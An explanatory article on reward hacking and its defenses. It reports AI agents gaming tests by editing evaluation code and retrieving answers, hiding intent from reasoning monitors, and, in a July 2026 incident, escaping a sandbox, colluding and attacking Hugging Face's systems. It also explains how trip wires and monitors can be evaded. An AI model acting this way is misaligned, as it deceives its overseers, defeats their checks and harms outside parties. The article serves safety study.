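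For example, suppose the robot plans ten minutes ahead and earns 1 point a minute for cleaning. It could instead spend two minutes installing a new reward function that gives 100 points a minute for doing nothing. If the robot counts whatever reward it will receive, cleaning is worth 10 points and the replacement 800. If it scores the whole plan with its present reward function, the replacement is worth 0, because the robot does no cleaning. A penalty of 50 for planning the replacement would lower its value to −50.

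Amodei and colleagues say only that lookahead could help "in some setups". The agent's model has to predict that the reward will be replaced. If a robot overwrites its score by accident, through a bug its model does not represent, it never makes a plan that the developers could penalize. The developers also have to recognize a plan to replace the reward, which is hard if the plan consists of numbers inside a neural network.

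Language models often write out their reasoning, which makes their plans easier to inspect. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warns in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model penalized for what a monitor finds in its reasoning may learn to hack in ways the monitor does not detect, or to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. METR suggests that developers use the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring function and repair it instead of punishing the model, which would be more robust but more difficult.

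Variable indifference is the broader idea of having an agent optimize some variables without trying to influence others. Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent that maximizes its reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people. They describe this only as an intuition about directing a powerful optimizer's efforts away from parts of its environment. One way to implement it is to value each plan as if the protected variable kept its normal value. The robot would then assign a value of 0 to replacing its reward function, because it would calculate as if the original were still in force.

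They warn that a designer using indifference might protect the wrong variable, or only a partially observed version of the right one. Suppose the designer makes the robot indifferent to the ratings that office workers enter on their forms. The robot could still profit from putting the workers in a good mood before they judge the office, if their mood also affects other signals in its reward. A robot that is indifferent to its reward function also has no reason to avoid damaging it, so it will not steer its mop around a cable to the reward computer.

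### Blinding, trip wires and MIRI's objection

Adversarial blinding is meant to keep the agent from understanding how its reward arises. A second network predicts a chosen variable from the agent's internal activity, and training penalizes the agent when the predictions are accurate. Amodei and colleagues also describe the goal as removing or penalizing the mutual information between the agent and that variable, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

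Suppose a robot's scoring program uses one of two rules with equal probability. If the best guess of the rule from the robot's internal activity is right half the time, the mutual information between the rule and that activity is 0 bits. If the guess is always right, it is 1 bit. At 90% accuracy, with errors equally likely for both rules, it is about 0.53 bits, so the robot could still use what it has learned about the rule to its advantage.

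"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls blinding "cross-validation for agents", after the practice of testing a model on data held back from its training. The paper names no weaknesses, but the method has at least two. First, an agent can exploit a flaw it does not understand. In the gridworld experiment with the bucket, random exploration and ordinary training were enough for the agent to do this. Second, every reward the agent receives reveals something about the reward function, so training works against the blinding. Blinding should therefore do more against hacks that require planning than against those an agent finds by chance.

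Trip wires are deliberate weaknesses that an agent could exploit but would not if it had the right goal. Developers monitor them and stop the agent immediately if it exploits one. Amodei and colleagues proposed them as a way to reduce the risk of reward hacking or at least diagnose it, not as a solution. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent could recognize a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

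The value of trip wires therefore depends on how well they blend in. Suppose a system has five real weaknesses and five trip wires, and an agent tries three of the ten at random. It avoids all the trip wires with a probability of

5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 ≈ 0.08,

so the developers catch it 92% of the time. If the agent can recognize four of the five trip wires, it chooses among six weaknesses, and the developers catch it only half the time. A developer who sees fewer alarms can't tell from that alone whether the agent has become more honest or better at recognizing traps.

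Both defenses conflict with MIRI's long-term standard, under which Taylor and colleagues rejected solutions that depend on a system's ignorance of a "discoverable fact". A system could discover how the scorer works and which of ten weaknesses are traps. Taylor and colleagues add that a system has an incentive to conceal a flaw in its objective if it knows its programmers would repair the flaw. Such a system would have a reason to avoid trip wires even if nobody had trained it to.

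They also cite Paul Christiano's practical argument that if safety techniques do not scale with a system's intelligence, a gap opens between what developers can do safely and what they can do efficiently. For example, a company that has to keep its agents uninformed about their work would get worse performance from them.

The objection applies to some of the six defenses more than others. A sandbox that developers have tested but not proved secure may hold only because the agent has not yet found a way out. If they could prove that no way out exists, the agent could know the whole design and still remain inside, although the proof would cover only the parts of the machine it describes. Lookahead and indifference, if they work, do not depend on the agent's ignorance, because an agent that gains nothing by tampering can safely know how to do it.

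The word "discoverable" also allows some secrets. An inspector might wait until the robot has cleaned ten rooms and then pick two at random to search thoroughly. The robot can know the whole procedure but not which rooms the inspector will pick, since nobody has decided yet. If skipping a room saves effort worth 5 points and the penalty for being caught is 50, the expected penalty for skipping one room is 0.2 × 50 = 10 points, which is more than the effort saved. This secrecy would meet MIRI's standard, but it does not help if the search misses the mess.

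### What changes when agents can see the scoring code

Language model agents now often work in the same computer environment as the tests that score them. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one of these tasks, o3 eventually hacked its reward in every run. Its methods included changing the code that evaluated its answers and retrieving the correct answer from the scoring system.

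METR first suggested an explanation based on visibility: o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn attention to the possibility. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different supporting software for the two sets of tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of visible scoring code. METR also thought it had probably missed some cases.

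Zhong and colleagues varied agents' access to the tests while keeping the tasks the same. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, which is nearly inevitable because an agent can hardly satisfy a wrong test it has never seen. The more informative result is that agents also got worse at the original, solvable tasks, since they could no longer use the tests to check their repairs. Making the tests read-only restored performance but still allowed the other forms of cheating.

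Telling agents not to cheat has had uneven effects. METR found that such instructions made almost no difference to o3 on one task, even though o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its hacks matched the user's intention. In a small one-week replication on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o3 cheated in all ten runs, and clearer instructions did not help. Adding a line that threatened disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. Zhong and colleagues used a strict prompt to reduce GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems from 92% to 1%, but on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt reduced it only from 66% to 54%.

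### The effect of hardened environments

Thaman measured the effect of careful engineering when honest solutions are available. Thirteen models used a command line and a Python interpreter for tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. A grader outside the agents' sandbox recomputed the results, and a separate set of rules checked the logs for exploits, so a run could produce a correct result and still be flagged. Thaman checked 50 of the flagged runs by hand and agreed with the flag in 47.

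Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tampering with the evaluation was o3's most frequent exploit and accounted for 19% of all exploits. Overall, agents more often skipped required steps or took answers from files outside the task. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and pretraining with R1-Zero but received much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. All of the training after pretraining differed between the two models, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

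The baseline environment followed common practice by keeping grading scripts and leftover data in folders the agent could read. Thaman then added four protections, separately and together.

| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% |
| Randomized file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step really took place | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task does not need | 4.1% |
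| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict checks and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four together | 0.8% |

If each measure had removed its usual share of the exploits the others left, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit. The actual figure was 0.8%, which suggests that the measures covered somewhat different weaknesses. The agents completed 82.8% of the tasks in the hardened environment and 83.2% in the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

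Hardening barely reduced honest performance here, whereas hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* had lowered it. Thaman removed material that an honest agent did not need, which is probably the most favorable case for isolation. Part of the improvement is mechanical, because an agent cannot copy answers from a file that has been removed. The result shows that the agents had fewer opportunities to cheat, but it is little evidence of how they would behave if they found a new one.

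Some of the hacking returned when Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the opportunities to cheat. The harder tasks took a median of 23 tool calls to solve honestly, up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be reliable by itself. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five newer models in games, also found that hacking increased with difficulty in most cases. When the models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had started hacking tended to do it again. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that an agent that finds an easy source of high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

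Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluations keep developing along with the models. *EvilGenie* found no significant trend in reward hacking over time, but could not rule out that the behavior had moved to harder tasks.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the isolation set up for the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

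METR judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained no points from the attack. METR cautioned that there were so many records that it had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and that these agents were often unreliable.

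OpenAI had not set out to test adversarial blinding, but the case is relevant to it. The agents did not know how the scorer worked, and their uncertainty gave them a reason to investigate it. They caused harm far outside their task while acting on a false belief.

The incident also supports the warning that engineering will not catch every bug. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a service that the sandbox exposed to them. Some failures were more ordinary. OpenAI had not monitored the agents' reasoning during these evaluations, and it estimates that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had noticed related behavior in late May, but the company did not respond adequately to the warning.

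OpenAI traces part of the behavior to a training run that contributed to the main model involved. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this. A better sandbox would limit what such a model can reach without changing what it has learned to look for. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

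OpenAI responded by strengthening isolation and requiring monitoring of its more capable models when they use tools in training and evaluations. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. OpenAI is therefore also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

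Zhong and colleagues tested a simple version of this in 2025, without retraining. They let agents end an impossible task by flagging it for a human. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

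## Reducing the pressure on the reward

An agent that can return a broken task to a person does not have to keep looking for a way to pass it. Taylor and colleagues wanted a more general form of this restraint, which they called mild optimization. Under this approach, the reward stays imperfect, but the system tries less hard to maximize it.

Taylor and colleagues define a mild optimizer only intuitively, as a system that achieves its goals pretty well with pretty high probability, without spending more effort or ingenuity than that takes. Developers already used makeshift versions of this idea. Designers of commercial games often limit how many moves ahead a computer chess player may search, because their real goal, to challenge the human player without crushing them, is hard to specify. Developers also use early stopping, which ends training before a model fits its data too closely.

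A general method would need a measure of how hard a system is optimizing. Researchers had proposed several related measures, including a measure of "universal intelligence", but Taylor and colleagues knew of nobody who had used one to penalize excessive optimization. They wanted the penalty to make a system finish quickly and waste little, which is different from making it less intelligent.

### Why a target is not enough

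Setting a target, the obvious way to limit a search, fails if the system maximizes the probability that it has met the target. Suppose a system has to make 1,000 paperclips. After counting them once it may be 99% sure that it has made enough, and after checking the count with a second sensor, 99.9% sure. Another check always adds a little certainty, so the system never has a reason to stop using resources, even though the target was small.

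Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that agents should satisfice, a term from the economist Herbert Simon for accepting the first option that is good enough. The system could stop looking once it finds a plan with a 99.9% chance of success. Taylor and colleagues object that if such a system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible. This plan probably passes the test, because making too many also counts as success. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

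Satisficing works if the system finds easy, ordinary plans before extreme ones, but the method doesn't ensure that order. The target sets a minimum score but doesn't limit how the system reaches it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, first author of MIRI's agenda, had proposed a method that does limit this. MIRI announced Taylor's paper on quantilizers in November 2015, using the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

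A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, which is a range of actions with known probabilities that are acceptably safe on average, such as the actions people normally take. It ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the designers of the office robot have 10,000 recordings of people cleaning, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 copies one of the 100 highest-scoring recordings at random. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to things people do.

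The safety guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is any harm that the reward leaves out. This cost is never negative, and its average over the trusted distribution is κ. Because the quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the distribution and scales up the rest, it picks no action with a probability higher than D(a)/q. Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most

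Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = κ/q.

Suppose we measure harm on a scale where 1 equals the value of a clean office, and people's ways of cleaning cause an average hidden harm of κ = 0.001. With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so the cleaning is still worth having. With q = 0.0001, the bound rises to 10, which is too high to guarantee that the cleaning is worth having.

The second figure can actually be reached. If one of the 10,000 recordings shows a person doing harm of 10 and the others are harmless, the average is 0.001. If the flawed reward also ranks this recording first, a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 will always copy it.

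Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy when the designers know nothing about the hidden cost except its average. To guarantee an expected cost of at most κ/q, they cannot let any action become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, because all the hidden cost might lie in that action. Under this limit, they get the most reward from a quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows until the probabilities add up to one.

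Taylor and colleagues call the assumption behind this proof adversarial because it supposes that the hidden cost is the least convenient one possible. This adversary exists only in the mathematics, whereas the proposal for an adversarial reward function requires a real agent to search for errors and a person to label them. A quantilizer's designers do not need to know where the errors are or how to find them.

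The bound also holds no matter how cleverly the system ranks the actions. It fits MIRI's long-term standard unusually well because it does not rely on the system failing to discover something.

However, it applies only to a single choice. If a robot makes 20 choices in a row and picks each from the better half of the options, a particular sequence can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as before. This does not matter much if the harms of separate choices add up, but it does if the choices are harmful only in combination. For example, moving one chair may be harmless, while moving 20 blocks a fire exit. The designers can avoid the problem by having the robot choose among complete plans, but they then need a trusted distribution over those plans.

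### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens if the reward can leave out benefits as well as harms. If the hidden benefit of an action can be as large as b, the guaranteed true reward is the expected stated reward minus

κ/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With b = 0, this is the original bound. With b = 1 and q = 0.01, the second term alone is 99. The guarantee weakens this much because benefits can offset harms in the average. If half of all cleaners do 10 points of unrecorded good and the other half do 10 points of unrecorded harm, the good and harm average to 0, yet the top 1% could all come from the harmful half. Carey proves that only plain imitation has any guarantee when hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unbounded.

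Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a stated reward that differed from the true one:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the stated reward was how far to the right it was. A reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward, but the stated reward was how far it leaned forward. The agent leaned over and fell.
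- In Video Pinball, the stated reward was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted points for a known trick. The agent used the trick, which was to trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table so that it bounced there indefinitely.

Each quantilizer learned to imitate the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations, ranging from the top half to the top 1%. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. But the only clear improvement over a system that imitated all the demonstrations came in Hopper, from the quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee.

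The amount of data may be part of the reason. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper, so the top 1% contained about 38. The top 1% contained nine for Mountain Car and only four for Video Pinball, which is very little to learn a game from. The experiments give good evidence against maximizing a flawed reward, but they leave it unclear whether a quantilizer is worth the extra effort when the designers could simply train a system to imitate people.

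Video Pinball closely resembles the games with deliberate glitches that Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2016. They wanted a series of such games so that researchers could look for methods likely to work elsewhere too. Carey's version used players' demonstrations from a single game with one familiar trick, so it provides little evidence about whether restraint learned in one game carries over to another.

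### The trusted distribution

According to Taylor and colleagues, the main problem with quantilizers is finding a suitable trusted distribution. A random action from the whole distribution has to be safe, while a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task.

People's normal behavior probably meets both conditions for office cleaning, but it does not meet both for the agenda's opening example, a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. If one in a million of the plans people might write would work, the designers need q to be about one in a million, and with κ = 0.001 the bound on the hidden cost is 1,000. To bring the bound back to 0.1, they would need a distribution of plans with an average hidden cost of one ten-millionth, and they would have to know this without checking the plans individually. So quantilizers are most useful for tasks that people already do fairly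 well.

An action from a trusted distribution can also start an ordinary maximizer. For example, an office manager who has to schedule the cleaning might write a program that searches for the best schedule, and a quantilizer could copy this action. Taylor and colleagues saw the same danger for mild optimization in general, since a system could acquire more resources or hand its calculations to something else. They hoped that work on their eighth topic, removing a system's default incentives to do such things, would make it possible to limit a system's capabilities reliably.

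Quantilizers have been slow to reach practical use. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. A reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train one is an open problem. The reply compares quantilizers with Forethought's own proposal for risk-averse AI, in which each further gain is worth less to the system than the last. Such a system would still maximize expected utility but would have less reason to gamble on an extreme outcome.

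### Best-of-n sampling as a rough quantilizer

For a language model, a natural candidate for a trusted distribution is the model's output before developers optimize the model against a reward. Best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty limit how far the optimized system can depart from that distribution.

Best-of-n sampling has almost the same guarantee as a quantilizer. The hidden cost of the winning candidate cannot exceed the total hidden cost of all n candidates, and each candidate's hidden cost is κ on average. The expected cost is therefore at most nκ, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. For example, picking the best of 100 candidates is about as safe in the worst case as picking at random from the top 1%.

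The earlier invented case, in which one candidate in 1,000 was worthless but scored 20, comes very close to this worst case. If choosing a worthless candidate has a cost of 1, κ is 0.001 and the bound for 100 candidates is 0.1. The actual chance of choosing one was 9.5%, which gives an expected cost of 0.095.

### Why a penalty for drift guarantees less

The KL penalty limits the average departure from the starting model, whereas a quantilizer limits the departure for each output. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from its trusted distribution. If the trusted distribution would choose a flaw once in 1,000 times, the quantilizer chooses it at most 10% of the time. A policy limited only to the same KL divergence could choose that flaw about 75% of the time if it otherwise stayed close to the starting model.

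The size of an error also matters under a KL penalty, because training multiplies an output's probability by the factor e^(r/λ), which is far larger for a score of 20 than for a score of 11. A quantilizer and best-of-n sampling use only the ranking of outputs, which is the same with either score. The table shows all three methods applied to the invented case.

| Method | Chance of a worthless output | Average true reward |
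|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1% | 9.4 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Best of 10 | 1% | 9.0 |
| Best of 100 | 10% | 9.0 |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 2% | 6.5 |
| KL penalty, λ = 3 | 9% | 6.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 2 | 43% | 4.6 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | Over 99% | 0.04 |

In this case, a developer who weakens the penalty to get more improvement loses nearly everything before the average true reward rises much above 6.7. Carey similarly points out that methods that add a reward for imitation to the ordinary reward were not designed for flawed rewards, and that the losses can be arbitrarily severe when they are used with one.

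Capping the reward removes much of this weakness. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, training under the penalty cannot make any output more than e^(R/λ) times as likely as before. With R = 10 and λ = 5, that factor is about 7.4, so an average hidden harm of 0.001 can rise to at most about 0.0074. Together, the cap and the penalty give the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, and developers can use them with their existing training methods.

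The errors of real reward models are usually less extreme than those in the table, so the results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. About half of the apparent improvement in the rent-seeking language models was illusory despite a KL penalty, whereas the search that produced high-scoring gibberish had no penalty. The penalty therefore seems to prevent the worst failures, but a good deal of ordinary reward hacking still occurs.

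The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived in 2026 gives a rough idea of how much search is worthwhile. For a reward model trained on 600 comparisons, their formula allows no further gain beyond a KL divergence of about 7.1, even if every comparison is relevant to the prompt. Best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence at around 3,300 candidates. The useful limit may be much lower in practice. Khalaf and others found that even the mildest optimization can lower the true reward.

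### The case against building in a conflict

Amodei and colleagues concluded that, because optimizers are strong, the reward function should search for its own errors. Other researchers agree that optimizers find such errors, but hold that if a system is searching for ways to get around its checks, its designers have already made a mistake.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states as a design rule that an advanced AI and its human operators should never come into conflict. Designers who give an AI an off-switch should first ask how to build a system that wants the switch to exist, not how to defend the switch against the system. They should likewise aim for a system that would not try to use the internet even if it had access, before they think about disconnecting its computers.

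The argument treats an AI as a search for strategies. If designers rely on a system searching for an escape and finding none, they have to anticipate every kind of strategy that a possibly superhuman search might consider. Even if the search fails, they have used computing power on a search they did not want. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with one part that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it.

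An adversarial reward function sets two parts of a system against each other, since one is trained to find whatever scores well and the other to stop it from succeeding. Arbital prefers directing a system towards the right actions, or limiting what it considers, as a quantilizer does. It allows opposing measures as a fallback. Engineers build a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts, but they don't plan for the core to melt. On this view, a reward agent could be a reasonable precaution, as long as the designers expected it to find nothing serious.

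Arbital calls implementing this principle a major open problem. Suppose designers want a system that accepts a shutdown button. If they add a goal that the button should exist, the system has an incentive to keep people from pressing it. If they add a goal that people be able to press the button when they choose, the system has an incentive to influence their choice. If they add a goal of shutting down after a press, the system may first build another system to finish its task. After each correction, the original incentive can still appear in another form, because a system that has shut down cannot complete its task.

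Taken literally, Arbital's principle that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them would also rule out some useful work. A reward agent searches for behavior that a person would reject, but it reports that behavior for correction instead of carrying it out. Software companies similarly hire people to attack their products so that they can fix the flaws. The principle is more convincing when it applies only to a policy that benefits from the errors it finds.

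### Turner's objection to robust grading

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, applied a similar argument to learned evaluators in 2022. Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". In robust grading, an evaluator scores the agent's plans and no plan can fool it.

The argument depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. One robot might want the office to be clean, while another wants plans that an inspector would rate highly. They may behave alike while both are fairly simple, but as they become more capable, the second has a reason to look for plans that the inspector overrates, including plans that would confuse or manipulate the inspector. The first could also be mistaken about how clean the office is, but it has no reason to look for such mistakes. A more careful inspector does not change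 what the second robot wants.

Turner concludes that designers should give up on agents whose only aim is a high evaluation. This conclusion does not apply to using rewards in training, because a reward changes the agent's decision-making habits, and the trained agent may come to care about clean offices without caring about the reward. Turner claims that it is easy to describe plausible ways to train an agent without a robust evaluator.

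Critics have replied that something must strongly select an agent's plans, and that good outcomes need an explanation with or without an evaluator. An evaluator that reflects what people want at least partly explains why the plans might be good. A robot with its own idea of a clean office could get that idea slightly wrong and pursue it against people's wishes. Another objection is that agents that search all possible plans would outcompete those that do not. Turner answers that such a search is wasteful because the agent has to protect its own judgment from the misleading plans it finds.

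The objection applies less directly to the 2016 proposal than it may seem. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with the reward that trains an agent, and training can reinforce behavior that exploits errors in the reward even if the agent never thinks about the reward. When small language models learned to invent facts, training had reinforced the answers that a reward model overrated. The language models probably had no plan to deceive it. Designers who want a robot that cares about clean offices would also have to train it somehow, and errors in the training signal could give it the wrong goal.

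### Whether "adversarial" is the right word

A third position, raised in discussions of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, is that "adversarial" merely redescribes reward maximization. A policy that exploits an error has only found a high value of the function it was given, so the underlying problem is a lack of information about what people want. Adversarial training of the reward can still help, but it leaves an imbalance, because a policy can query the reward model without limit while the reward model depends on a limited supply of human judgments.

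This is accurate for the simpler cases, such as the boat in CoastRunners. It fits less well when an agent knows that something is checking it. OpenAI's agents investigated how the scorer worked and acted on their beliefs about it, which is close to the search for ways around safeguards that Arbital warns against.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by FAR.AI, considers helper systems that train or monitor a main system. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system is aware of its own situation. The main system is less likely to exploit a helper whose output has little to do with its goal, such as a tool that only inspects its internal workings. A developer with two equally fallible checks could therefore train on one and keep the other out of training, where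 the main system is under less pressure to find its errors.
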